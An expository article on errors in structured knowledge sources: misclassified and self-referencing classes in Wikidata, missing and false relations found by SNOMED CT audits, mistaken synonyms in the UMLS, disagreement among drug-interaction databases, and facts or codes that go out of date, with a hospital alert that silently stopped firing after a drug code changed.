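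People confuse "instance of" with "subclass of" partly because English uses "is a" for both. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) lists this among the causes, along with large automated imports. Shenoy and colleagues found 444,000 cases in which editors had replaced "subclass of" with "instance of", and 44,000 in which they had done the reverse. For example, Chemical Markup Language was once listed as a subclass of markup language, although it is one particular language.

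Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, looked for these mistakes by working out the "order" of each class. A first-order class, such as "ship", has only individual things as members. A second-order class, such as "watercraft type", has only first-order classes as members. No class with members can be both. But in June 2024, according to Wikidata's own statements, about 2.45 million classes were second-order, and about 2.39 million of these were also first-order.

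Even "human" failed to qualify as a first-order class, because several people were instances of themselves. "Bennifer", the press's name for a celebrity couple, was an instance of Jennifer Lopez. Patel-Schneider and Doğan found 120 items that were instances of themselves. Seven were very general classes such as "entity", for which this is correct, and they fixed the other 113. After this and some related edits, the number of classes that appeared to be of at least the sixth order fell from 1,413 to 722. (They doubted that any class should be above the third.)

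Other faults were harder to fix. The researchers removed a faulty link above more than 3,000 third-order chemistry classes, but the number of third-order classes that were also second-order then rose from 3,159 to 3,446. Other links in biochemistry created the same conflict, and other editors were changing Wikidata in the meantime.

Patel-Schneider and Doğan cite two earlier counts of classes that are both an instance and a subclass of the same class. Brasileiro and colleagues found 15,177 cases in early 2016, and Dadalto and colleagues found more than 2 million about five years later. The later cases were concentrated in biology, which may reflect bulk imports of genes and proteins.

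### How one wrong link spreads

Subclass links can also form a cycle. In Wikidata, "axiom" was a subclass of "first principle", which was a subclass of "principle", which was a subclass of "axiom". A program that follows all three links would conclude that every axiom is a principle and every principle is an axiom.

Editors can also declare two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. This can expose a wrong subclass link that otherwise looks normal. In an example from Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, an editor had made "linguistic rights activist" a subclass of "social movement". For any person filed as such an activist, a program could then reason as follows:

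1. The person is an instance of linguistic rights activist.
2. Every linguistic rights activist is a social movement.
3. Every social movement is an abstract entity.
4. The person is therefore an abstract entity.

Only the second step is wrong, but the false conclusion applies to every activist in the class and its subclasses. The activists also belong to "concrete object", through the class "political activist". A query can detect the contradiction only because editors had declared concrete objects and abstract entities disjoint.

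In August 2024, Wikidata had 7,027 pairs of classes that editors had declared disjoint, meaning that nothing should belong to both. Only 51 pairs had subclasses that belonged to both classes, but these pairs produced 86,042 violations by classes and almost 10 million by individual items. To trace the causes, Doğan and Patel-Schneider looked for the most general class in each conflict, which they call the culprit. For example, "bow" was classed as both a gun and a draft weapon, and its 26 subclasses inherited the conflict. They found 14,480 culprits, so fixing one would remove almost 700 violations on average.

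Nearly three quarters of the culprits were related to "gene". Wikidata used one entry for both a sequence of bases, which is information, and the physical molecule. It put "gene" under "abstract entity", while thousands of the classes below it were also under "concrete object". Doğan and Patel-Schneider concluded that genes are physical and that removing the links that made them abstract would resolve more than 10,600 conflicts. "Biological sequence" had a similar double meaning and was causing about 50,000 violations. They kept it as abstract, citing an outside biomedical vocabulary that treats such sequences as data. The contradictions showed that there was an error in each case, but people had to decide which meaning to keep.

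Wikidata has many contributors who can disagree about such decisions, while YAGO has a much smaller team that can simply make them. Suchanek and colleagues quote a Wikidata community discussion in which the messy top of the hierarchy was called "not fully solvable without some dictator to decide and enforce it".

### Contradictions in DBpedia

DBpedia takes a more traditional approach and writes its schema in a formal logical language. Programs called reasoners can draw conclusions from the schema and the facts together, and report any contradictions. But reasoners normally use a rule in such a language to draw a conclusion, not to check the data. For example, a false DBpedia triple gave Rodrigo Salinas's birthplace as Puebla F.C., a football club. If the schema specifies that every birthplace is a place, a reasoner concludes that the club is a place. It finds a contradiction only if the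 schema also specifies that no football club is a place.

One remedy is to borrow such distinctions from another schema. Ferranti and colleagues describe a 2015 project in which Paulheim and Gangemi linked DBpedia to DOLCE, a schema of very general categories, and used a reasoner to check for contradictions between the two. They wanted to find systematic errors in how DBpedia is built, where one faulty extraction rule can produce the same mistake in many entries.

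### Correcting the fact or changing the rule

An editor can clear a violation by changing either the facts or the rule, and Ferranti and colleagues classify repairs this way. Repairs to facts include deleting or replacing the offending statement, adding a missing one, and changing a qualifier. Repairs to rules include deleting a constraint, adding to its list of permitted values, and adding subclass links. For example, if a birthplace must be a location and Wikidata does not yet treat hamlets as locations, one new subclass link can clear the violations for everyone born in a hamlet.

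They then identified which changes could explain why each violation present in 2019 was gone by 2023. For constraints that forbid particular values, 92% of repairs involved deleting the statement. For constraints that require the value to have some other statement, such as an occupation for each member of a film's cast, 85% involved adding a missing statement.

For other types of rule, editors mostly changed the rule itself. They deleted the rule in 74% of the repairs for rules against using two properties together, 73% for single-value rules and 70% for rules on permitted qualifiers. Adding subclass links contributed to about a third of the repairs for type constraints. Listing an item as an exception never accounted for more than 3% of the repairs.

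These shares can add up to more than 100%, because several changes may each have been enough to clear the same violation. Ferranti and colleagues compared only two copies of Wikidata, so they also could not tell which change came first. For example, one editor might have corrected a fact in 2020 and another might have deleted the rule in 2022.

Changing one rule can greatly change the number of violations. Editors cleared 375,000 violations by dropping a requirement to give a "point in time" for each political or other position a person has held. They cleared 396,000 by revising the list of occupations that a cast member may have, but the cast member property also gained 863,000 new violations over the same period. A falling count may therefore mean only that editors have relaxed a rule, in which case an AI system would retrieve the same facts as before.

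### True statements that break rules, and false ones that do not

Relaxing a rule is often the right repair, because the rule itself can be wrong. The property "towards" was meant for transport stops, and all 64 items that used it broke this rule. Of these, 28 were veins, for which editors had used the property to record the direction of blood flow. Shenoy and colleagues suggest extending the rule to cover veins. Doğan and Patel-Schneider found that Wikidata divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, with no overlap, so a seaplane could not be classified properly.

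A rule can also be sound in general but have exceptions. The Canary Islands have two capitals at once, so editors have listed them as an exception to the single-capital rule. Stralsund was the capital of Swedish Pomerania until 1815, but the statement recording this counted as a violation because it used a qualifier for the end date that was not on the permitted list. Other violations only show that an entry is incomplete. All 46,327 statements giving the votes a candidate received broke a rule that the entry must also name the office contested, though the vote counts may all have been correct.

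False statements can also obey every constraint, and stricter rules do not always help. If an editor changed Messi's birthplace from Rosario to Buenos Aires, the false statement would still meet the rule that a place of birth must be a location. It would also meet a stricter rule that required a city in Argentina.

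## Errors in medical terminologies and drug databases

SNOMED CT has a much stricter structure than Wikidata. It defines concepts in a formal logic, and a program checks the logic before each release. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) reports that the December 2025 edition had more than 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships. Audits have still found hundreds of missing or false relationships that the program did not catch.

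### How SNOMED CT defines a concept

An author defines a concept by linking it to others. Is-a relations connect it to broader concepts, and attributes describe its characteristics, such as the part of the body that a disease affects. Abeysinghe, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*, give this example from the March 2020 US edition (a neoplasm is an abnormal growth, which may or may not be cancer):

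```
Neoplasm of peripheral nerves of abdomen
    is a:                   Neoplasm of peripheral nerves of trunk
    is a:                   Neoplasm of abdomen
    associated morphology:  Neoplasm
    finding site:           Structure of peripheral nerve of abdomen
```

Authors write definitions rather than entering every is-a relation by hand. A program called a classifier compares the definitions and derives the hierarchy that most users see. For example, the concept "malignant neoplasm of peripheral nerve of abdomen" has the same finding site as the concept above, and its morphology is a malignant neoplasm, which is a kind of neoplasm. Every part of its definition is the same as or narrower than the corresponding part above, so it should be a subtype of that concept.

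The classifier draws this conclusion only if an author has marked the broader concept as "fully defined", meaning that its definition is enough to distinguish it from similar concepts. Otherwise the concept is "primitive". Its definition is then true of every case but not enough to identify one, so the classifier derives no subtypes from it. In March 2020, the abdominal nerve concept was primitive, and the malignant kind was missing from its subtypes. By March 2021, the concept was fully defined and its subtypes included the malignant kind. Until then, a search for neoplasms of the abdominal nerves would have left out the malignant ones.

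A classifier can also report contradictions, but only those that its logical language can express. SNOMED CT uses a fairly simple language, EL, which cannot declare two classes disjoint, as *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) points out. Unlike Wikidata's editors, SNOMED CT's authors therefore cannot declare that nothing belongs to both "procedure" and "body structure". If an author filed one concept under both, the classifier would report nothing wrong.

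### Two errors that passed the classifier

Wei and Bodenreider of the NLM investigated why the classifier had missed two mistakes that human reviewers had found among SNOMED CT's specimen concepts.

The first was a missing is-a relation. "Specimen obtained by amputation" should have been a subtype of "surgical excision sample", but the two were siblings. Both were fully defined, one by the procedure "amputation" and the other by "excision". Amputation is a kind of excision, but SNOMED CT listed these two procedures as siblings as well. The classifier correctly applied the definitions it had, so the missing relation between the procedures led to the missing relation between the specimens.

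Wei and Bodenreider tested a repair on their own copy of the terminology. They made excision the parent of amputation, left the specimen concepts unchanged and reran the classifier, which took about 17 minutes. The classifier automatically moved amputation specimens under excision specimens.

The second mistake was a duplicate concept. A leukocyte is a white blood cell, but SNOMED CT had both "leukocyte specimen" and "white blood cell sample", with the first filed as a subtype of the second. A classifier treats two concepts as equivalent if their definitions match, but it could not do so here because "leukocyte specimen" was primitive, or not fully defined. When Wei and Bodenreider marked it as fully defined, the classifier reported the two as equivalent.

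Overlapping concepts can also distort tests of AI systems. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents using systematized nomenclature of medicine* (2026) tested how well language models link medical text to SNOMED CT concepts. SNOMED CT has two concepts for a common stroke scale, but the answer key accepted only one, so clinically valid answers counted as wrong.

Neither of the 2010 mistakes produced a contradiction. A missing relation rarely does, because the classifier treats anything unstated as unknown rather than false (the open-world assumption). False relations can also go in without causing a contradiction. Cui, Bodenreider and colleagues (2018) found a cyst of the back part of the eye filed under disorders of the front part (*Auditing SNOMED CT hierarchical relations based on lexical features of concepts*). The classifier can also infer new false relations from a faulty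 definition. In the January 2010 release, it classified injuries to an artery in the foot as injuries of the abdomen, according to an earlier study cited in Agrawal (2018), *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*.

### Grouping concepts by their attributes

Experts have to find such errors by reading, so auditors use programs to pick out the places where errors are likely. One approach is to build an abstraction network, a simplified map of a hierarchy. For the specimen concepts, it works like this:

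1. The program lists the types of attribute that each concept has. Specimens can have five, including the substance, the procedure used to obtain it and the part of the body it came from.
2. It puts concepts with exactly the same types into one group. "Surgical excision sample" has only a procedure. "Abscess swab" has a procedure and a morphology, so it goes into a different group.
3. Within each group, it gathers each of the topmost concepts into a family with its descendants. The procedure-only group had four families, headed by "swab", "scrapings", "surgical excision sample" and "specimen obtained by amputation".
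4. An expert reads the result. The heads of families should not be subtypes of each other, so an expert who sees the last two side by side can notice that one belongs under the other.

Auditors can also use the groups to decide where to look first. *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) looked for groups that were suspiciously large and had few attributes. Of the 5,812 concepts for eye and vision findings in the January 2018 release, 1,301 had a finding site as their only attribute, like the very general concept at the top of that hierarchy. Many of these definitions were probably unfinished.

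Two reviewers, one of them an ophthalmologist, examined a random sample of 96 of the 1,301 concepts and found that 42 lacked relationships they should have had. For example, "decreased red reflex" had no relationship recording that the examiner had looked at the red reflex, or that the result was a decrease. Among 96 eye and vision concepts from outside the group, 24 lacked relationships. In this second sample, the problem affected 20 of the 54 primitive concepts but only 4 of the 42 fully defined ones.

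The sample in which 42 out of 96 concepts had errors came from the most suspect group, so that proportion can't be used as the error rate for SNOMED CT. Weighting the two samples by the sizes of the groups they represent gives a rate of about 29% for all eye and vision concepts. The rate may be lower in other parts of SNOMED CT, because Zheng and colleagues chose this hierarchy for its large group of thinly defined concepts.

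The reviewers did not report their findings to SNOMED International, but by January 2020 it had corrected 23 of the 42 concepts in which they had found errors, which is good evidence that they were right about those 23. Agreement was weaker in a parallel audit of the NCI Thesaurus, the terminology of the US National Cancer Institute. One reviewer reported that 232 of 513 concepts for biological processes lacked relationships, but the head of the Thesaurus team agreed about only 99. For instance, the reviewer wanted to record a hormone as the product of its own secretion, and the team's head replied that secreting a hormone is different from producing it.

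Most of the disagreement was about whether to record certain processes as parts of larger ones. The team's head accepted only 4 of 113 such suggestions. Yet by mid-2020, 129 of the audited concepts in the Thesaurus had gained this kind of relationship, and Zheng and colleagues say their study inspired the change. Whether a relationship is "missing" can depend on editorial policy as well as biology.

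### Concepts with two lowest common ancestors

Another method uses the shape of the hierarchy. A lowest common ancestor of two concepts is a concept that covers both, with no more specific concept below it that also does. In a lattice, each pair of concepts has only one. If a pair has more than one, auditors call the part of the hierarchy around it a non-lattice subgraph, which often means that a relation or a concept is missing.

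Cui and colleagues found this one in the September 2017 US edition. Solid lines are is-a relations, with the broader concept on top, and the dotted line is a relation that SNOMED CT lacked:

```
   Superficial injury          Injury of lower extremity
     |            |               |                 |
     |            +-------+-------+                 |
     |                    |                         |
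 Friction        Superficial injury             Traumatic
 blisters        of lower limb                  blister of
 of the skin              :                     lower limb
     |                    :                         |
     +--------------------+-------------------------+
                          |
     Superficial traumatic blister of lower limb
```

Without the dotted line, "superficial injury of lower limb" and the blister concept at the bottom have two lowest common ancestors, the two concepts at the top. But a superficial blister of the lower limb is a superficial injury of the lower limb. Adding that relation puts the blister directly below the injury and removes the ambiguity.

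The program by Cui and colleagues suggests such repairs by comparing words. It collects the words in each concept's name and in the names of its ancestors within the subgraph. For "superficial injury of lower limb", this gives "superficial", "injury", "of", "lower", "limb" and "extremity". The blister's list has all six and several more, such as "traumatic" and "friction". If one concept's list contains every word in another's, the program suggests that the first concept is the narrower one.

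The September 2017 edition of SNOMED CT had 195,121 non-lattice subgraphs, and the program made suggestions for 14,380 of them. Two physicians reviewed 223 suggestions from a random sample of 200 small subgraphs and confirmed 185 (83%). One incorrect suggestion classified an infection of the toe web as an infection of the toe, but the web is the space between the toes. Some other incorrect suggestions resulted from false relations already in SNOMED CT, 22 of which the physicians found during their review.

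An earlier version of the method looked for four patterns in the wording of concept names. *Evaluating the Quality and Interoperability of Biomedical Terminologies* (Bodenreider, 2018) reports that 6,801 non-lattice subgraphs in the September 2015 US edition of SNOMED CT matched one of these patterns. Experts reviewed in detail 59 of a random sample of 100 small matching subgraphs and found errors in all 59. This is a strong result for the method, but it is weak evidence of how common errors are in SNOMED CT, because the subgraphs were selected for their shape and wording.

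Abeysinghe and colleagues also compared definitions to find relations that the classifier misses because the broader concept is primitive. The abdominal nerve example came from this work. In the September 2021 US edition, their program suggested 982 missing relations, and two experts agreed that 118 of a random 150 (79%) were valid. One invalid suggestion was to file accidental poisoning by fenoprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, under accidental poisoning by an antirheumatic. The program suggested this because SNOMED CT already had the fenoprofen concept under "poisoning caused by antirheumatic".

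Editors usually have to repair these gaps by finding and correcting errors in the definitions rather than adding the missing link directly, because the classifier derives the hierarchy from the definitions. For the abdominal nerves, they changed the broad concept from primitive to fully defined and added a concept for benign neoplasms, which put a benign tumour in the same subgraph in its correct place.

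### Comparing similar names

Agrawal's audit assumed that procedures with similar names should have similar definitions. A program removed words such as "a" and "the" from the names and synonyms of the 57,805 procedures in SNOMED CT in January 2018. It then grouped procedures whose names still had at least five words and differed by a single word. The resulting 13,202 sets covered 36% of all procedures.

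In 73% of the sets, at least one procedure had a different number of parents, attributes or attribute groups from the others. Agrawal randomly selected 50 of these sets, and one auditor found inconsistencies in 29 of them and in 42 of their 146 procedures. For example, the first stage of an operation to repair an omphalocele, a birth defect of the abdominal wall, had the parent "first stage of staged operation". The second stage had no matching parent, so a search for later stages of operations would have missed it.

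The rate of 42 out of 146 again comes from concepts that already looked suspicious. Agrawal did not audit the sets whose members had matching structures, or the 64% of procedures outside any set. Two procedures with the same mistake would also look consistent, as with the amputation error that Wei and Bodenreider described.

The program by Cui and colleagues skips any subgraph with "and" in a concept name, because such names tend to produce bad suggestions. But Burse, McArdle and Bertolotto (2020), in *Stop-word based contextual auditing to identify inconsistencies in SNOMED*, looked for names containing "and" or "with". They assumed that a disorder whose name combines two others should have both as parents. "Insomnia with sleep apnea" had only insomnia as a parent, so a search for patients with sleep apnea would have missed those recorded under the combined disorder. Their rule flagged 26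 of 92 disorders with three-word names, but no medical expert confirmed the results.

### How many errors remain, and how much they matter

In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 812 missing is-a relations that experts had confirmed in six earlier audits. By September 2023, SNOMED CT included 368 of them, or 45%.

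In one of those audits, a program found 3,228 possible missing relations, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random 100. If the same share of the rest were valid, SNOMED CT lacked about 2,900 relations, equal to about 0.6% of the roughly 500,000 is-a relations it already had. The true number must be higher, since each method finds some gaps that the others miss.

The harm from a missing relation depends on how many patients are recorded under the concepts it leaves out. Hao and colleagues measured this using the health records of about 7 million people in the United States. A search for "arthritis of knee" found only 47,552 patients because SNOMED CT did not list osteoarthritis of the knee as a subtype. Adding that relation raised the count to 660,907. Adding another missing relation, between two concepts for an unsteady gait, raised a count from 33,246 to 33,249.

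False relations in a terminology can make a search return too many patients. A search for "disturbance in content of thought" returned 212,681 patients, of whom only eight belonged in the results. SNOMED CT had wrongly classified the neutral concept "finding of thought content" as a type of disturbance, so the search included people with no recorded disturbance.

In the most recent audit, Lee and colleagues examined only 58 concepts for CT scans that Canada had added to its national edition as of May 2025. They found at least one potential problem in 38. The most common, affecting 28 concepts, was that a concept was primitive even though its attributes fully described it, the same kind of fault that hid the leukocyte duplicate. One author did the initial review, and locally added concepts may be worse than those in the international edition.

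Lee and colleagues also counted the reasons for retiring concepts from the international edition. By December 2025, SNOMED CT had retired 38,888 concepts as duplicates and 32,800 as ambiguous, but only 2,545 as "erroneous", a label for technical errors. These are cumulative totals, and they show what editors have found and removed rather than what is left. (Retired codes can cause trouble of their own in systems that still use them.)

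### Merging vocabularies in the UMLS

The UMLS inherits errors from its source vocabularies, and combining those vocabularies can add more. Each UMLS concept has an identifier, and programs treat names with the same identifier as synonyms. According to *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, UMLS editors assign these identifiers using word-matching programs and expert review, and some assignments are wrong.

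Bodenreider's report includes a case that looks like mistaken synonymy. When researchers used the UMLS to find SNOMED CT's equivalent of "bronchitis", they got three concepts: bronchitis, acute bronchitis and acute tracheobronchitis. Bronchitis can also be chronic, so the three are not equivalent. A program that relied on this match could apply facts about a short illness to a patient with a long-term one.

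Wrongly treating two terms as synonyms can also make a hierarchy circular, as happened in Wikidata with "axiom". Acute bronchitis, for example, is a kind of bronchitis. If a program merges the two but keeps the is-a relation between them, the merged concept becomes a subtype of itself. Combining vocabularies that disagree can create larger circles. If one vocabulary files A under B and another files B under A, the combined hierarchy is circular even if neither vocabulary is circular on its own. A program that follows is-a relations upwards may then never reach the top.

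The UMLS also assigns each concept one or more semantic types, which are broad categories such as "Anatomical Abnormality". Some assignments are poor. *Using contextual and lexical features to restructure and validate the classification* reports that "calcified nodule" had the type "Functional Concept" in the 2007AA release, though "Anatomical Abnormality" would have fitted much better.

Auditors can also look for errors by checking for concepts with suspicious combinations of semantic types. Some concepts correctly have two types. Baclofen, a muscle relaxant, is both an amino acid, peptide or protein and a pharmacologic substance, according to *A chemical specialty semantic network for the Unified Medical Language System* (2012). "Globular actin", however, had one type for proteins, which belongs to the chemicals and drugs group, and another for cell components, which belongs to the anatomy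 group. The UMLS may therefore have merged a molecule with a structure in the cell, which resembles the confusion over "gene" in Wikidata. This check would not reveal the bronchitis problem, because all three concepts are diseases.

These examples are 8 to 19 years old and do not establish an error rate for the current UMLS. They matter for AI because checkers such as FAITH depend on the UMLS.

### Disagreement among drug-interaction databases

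Clinicians look up drug interactions in reference databases, often through software that displays warnings. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the British National Formulary, the French medicines agency's Thesaurus, and Micromedex, a commercial product widely used in the United States. After standardising the drug names, it found 121,351 interacting pairs that appeared in at least one database. Only 6,970 (5.7%) appeared in all three, and 78% appeared in just one.

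Some of this difference arises because the databases cover different drugs. But even among pairs of the 690 ingredients that all three databases covered, only 15.6% appeared in all three and more than half in just one. The copies also dated from different months in 2018 and 2019, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

Narrower comparisons show the same pattern. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (2024) covered six blood thinners in three databases that clinicians use in Switzerland. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2022) and *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* (2026) looked at what particular groups of patients were taking.

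| Interactions | Databases compared | Pairs in at least one | In all | In only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 3 | 121,351 | 5.7% | 78% |
| Oral anticoagulants | 3 | 2,496 | 13% | 64% |
| Drugs taken by patients with multiple sclerosis | 3 | 1,684 | 19% | 53% |
| Herbal medicines with drugs | 4 | 120 | 1.7% | 87% |

The results of a checker that treats missing interactions as false would therefore depend largely on which database it used. With the French Thesaurus, it would reject 69% of the pairs listed in at least one of the three national references. With the BNF, it would reject 78% of the interactions in Micromedex.

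Databases that list the same drug interaction often disagree about how dangerous it is. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) compared the ratings of 107 interactions in three databases. Micromedex rated 65 of them as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. In the multiple sclerosis study, the reference work Stockley's rated 37% of its interactions as severe, while the Swiss database MediQ rated fewer than 1% of its own as severe. MediQ classed as mild 110 interactions that Stockley's rated as severe. If a language model called one of these 110 severe, its answer would match Stockley's but overstate the danger according to MediQ.

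Studies differ on whether drug databases agree more about the most dangerous interactions. Kontsioti and colleagues found that critical interactions were more likely to appear in several databases, but *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (2015) found almost no such effect. DrugBank, a database that researchers often use, contained 31% of the interactions labelled critical in the US terminology NDF-RT and 29% of those labelled significant.

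According to that study, the databases also disagree partly because no standard defines what counts as a drug interaction. Curators have to weigh the severity of the effect and the circumstances of the patients. Their aims also differ. *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years* (2023) pooled 15 sources and found little overlap among more than 2.5 million pairs, partly because some sources cover only a single field such as HIV or cancer. If a pair appears only in Micromedex, then Micromedex may be wrong, the other databases may be incomplete, or their curators may have known about the effect and considered it too minor to list. Finding out which is true requires clinical evidence about the two drugs, not just a comparison of the databases, and for many pairs there is little such evidence.

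## Facts and codes that have gone out of date

A statement that was once correct can become outdated for three reasons. The world may change, as when a country gets a new president. Accepted knowledge may change, as when geneticists decide that a DNA variant they had blamed for a disease is harmless. Or an identifier may change, as when a hospital gives a drug a new code but some of its software still looks for the old one.

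### When the world changes

Wikidata's editors can date a statement with the qualifiers "start time" and "end time". *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019) describes how Elizabeth Taylor's entry names Richard Burton as her spouse in two statements with different dates, because she married him twice. When a president leaves office, an editor can add an end date to the old statement and give the new one the rank "preferred". A program that reads the dates and ranks will find the current president, but one that ignores them will also find the former presidents. Leaving out statements ranked "deprecated" does not exclude the former presidents, because that rank is for statements no longer considered valid, not for ones that are merely outdated.

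Some systems overwrite the old value instead, which keeps them current but erases the history. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated facts in the memory of AI agents, warns against overwriting when the history matters, such as in audits or disputes about a person.

Dates help only where editors have entered them. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (Shrinivasan and Razniewski, 2022) examined Wikidata's entries for 2,533 Premier League footballers. For 99% of the players, at least one team had a date, but the next most often dated property, the number of matches played, had dates for only 3.9%. Fortunately, the undated properties the paper checked, such as the country a player represents, rarely changed in reality.

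Developers often download a snapshot of a knowledge base and keep using it while the original changes, so even a well-maintained statement can be out of date in their copy. Shrinivasan and Razniewski noted that a question-answering system called QAnswer still named Donald Trump as US president in March 2021, seven weeks after he left office.

The live version of Wikidata also lags behind events. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Apple updates its own knowledge graph, reports that facts appeared on Wikipedia an average of 69 days before they appeared on Wikidata. Its list of commonly stale properties includes population, net worth and date of birth. A date of birth never changes, so the paper probably counts missing or corrected values as well.

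### How quickly facts expire

Suppose that a share h of facts expires each year and a snapshot is t years old. If every fact was current when the developer made the snapshot, the share that has since expired is

1 − (1 − h)^t

For example, if 5% of facts expire each year, then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of a three-year-old snapshot is out of date.

The formula assumes that all facts are equally likely to expire, but a birthplace never changes, while a footballer may change teams within a year. Once most of the changeable facts have expired, the facts that are still correct are mostly permanent, so the formula overestimates how stale a very old snapshot is. But if users mostly ask about changeable facts, such as who runs a company, they will get outdated answers more often than the formula predicts.

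There is no good estimate of h for Wikidata or DBpedia as a whole. Wikidata receives between 300 and 1,100 edits per minute (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026, *WiDiff*), but most edits do not record a change in the world. Shrinivasan and Razniewski classified by hand 200 changes made to footballers' entries in 2020. Only 9% recorded something that had just happened, while 62% added older information and 29% were corrections. The share that recorded new events was 17% for a player's team and zero for the country a player represents.

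Comparing two snapshots has the same problem. *MQuAKE* (2023) compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 and found that most differences were schema changes. For example, editors had reclassified the *Encyclopédie* from an encyclopedia to a written work. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) collected 327,000 updates from a similar period, but these include new facts and entities as well as expired facts. Neither method can find an outdated statement that nobody has updated.

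Someone has to check statements against the world to find the outdated ones. Cortés and colleagues have made Wikidata's full edit history searchable, which should help researchers estimate how quickly the values of particular properties go out of date. Researchers will still need to separate edits that record a real change from edits that add an older fact late.

### When accepted knowledge changes

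In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the heart muscle thickens without an obvious cause. The disease affects about 1 in 500 people and is best known for killing young athletes. If doctors find the genetic variant responsible in one patient, they can test relatives for it.

*Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai, Funke and colleagues, 2016) searched DNA data from 4,300 white and 2,203 black Americans for variants that the expert-curated Human Gene Mutation Database listed as causing this disease. It found 94, five of which were much too common to cause it. Depending on the variant, 2.9% to 27.1% of the black Americans were carriers, compared with 0.02% to 2.9% of the white Americans.

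They then searched the records of a genetic testing laboratory in Boston for patients who had these variants. Between 2005 and 2007, the laboratory had told seven patients, aged 15 to 75, that one of two such variants was "pathogenic" or "presumed pathogenic". Five were of African ancestry, and the ancestry of the other two was not in the records. Another six patients, five of African and one of Asian ancestry, had reports that described one of the two variants as of unknown or debated significance. All these variants were later reclassified as benign.

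Five of the seven patients already had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, and the other two had symptoms or other signs of it. The reports were wrong about the cause, which mattered most for the patients' relatives. A relative with the harmless variant might give up sport and go through years of unnecessary screening, while one without it might stop being screened despite still being at risk. The records did not show whether anyone had contacted the families again after the reclassification.

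The mistake came from the two studies that first linked the variants to the disease. One compared patients with only 85 other people and the other with only 100, and neither explicitly included people of African ancestry. Manrai and colleagues calculated that a comparison group of 200 people would have had a 50% chance of ruling out the rarer variant as a cause of the disease, even if only 10% of the group were black Americans.

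In 2016, the database still listed four of the five common variants as disease-causing and had only added a question mark to the fifth. The study does not show that the laboratory had relied on this database for its reports, but a program that used the database that year would have repeated a conclusion the laboratory had already abandoned.

*ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* reports that such databases have since become more accurate. Reclassification is still common, though it seldom reverses a definite classification. *It Is Not Carved in Stone* reports that 13 of 45 re-evaluated variants (29%) from families with childhood heart-muscle disease changed category, nine of them from "unknown significance" to benign or likely benign. In *Genotype-Phenotype Relationship in Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, 10 of 33 uncertain variants changed category,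 seven to likely benign and three to likely pathogenic. These shares are not annual rates, and they describe patients' test results rather than the contents of a knowledge base.

### When a code changes

SNOMED CT keeps its retired concepts and usually records why editors retired them. Lee and colleagues' counts for December 2025 add up to about 143,800 retired concepts, of which only 9,041 were marked "outdated". Editors had moved 22,433 elsewhere and retired 15,807 for breaking editorial policy, and even more were duplicates or ambiguous. Editors therefore retired most codes to tidy the terminology, not because medicine had changed.

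These totals built up over many years, and there is no good figure for the share of concepts that editors retire in a typical release. Researchers who audit SNOMED CT have also paid little attention to staleness. Lee and colleagues collected 251 terms for quality problems from 70 studies, and only one term, "concept drift", referred to outdated content.

Frequent releases bring new medical knowledge to users sooner, but each release can also retire codes that other programs depend on. SNOMED International therefore publishes tables that link retired concepts to their replacements. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* gives the example of "unfamiliar environment", which had the code 224799004 when SNOMED CT classed it as an environment. Its replacement, classed as a finding, has the code 1186687002. A program can look up replacements automatically, but they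 do not suit every purpose. *Enriching a primary health care version of ICD-10 using SNOMED CT mapping* reports that each replacement had to be inspected by hand, and new links created where the suggested concept did not fit.

Reusing an old code is more dangerous than retiring it. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies*, which describes a collection of vocabularies for health research, reports that a few coding systems reuse codes, including the US National Drug Codes. A program that reads an old health record using the current list could mistake one drug for another. The OHDSI team avoids this by treating each meaning of a reused code as a separate concept with its own dates.

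### The thyroid alert that stopped

Amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, can damage the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore had an alert in its electronic records that reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year.

In February 2013, Adam Wright, a researcher at the hospital, tried to show this alert while demonstrating the record system. He used test patients who should have triggered it, but it didn't appear. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem to November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody had updated the alert, which still looked for code 40. The fault had lasted more than three years, and the hospital fixed it the next day.

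The number of alerts had fallen too slowly for anyone to notice. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts still worked. New patients had the new code, but they would not have triggered an alert in their first year even with the old one. The total then fell gradually as old patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. Over the whole period, the alert appeared 23,519 times, while a statistical model based on the normal periods predicted 33,293, a difference of about 9,774 missed alerts. Fewer patients than that were affected, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The study did not measure how many came to harm.

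### Why such failures are silent

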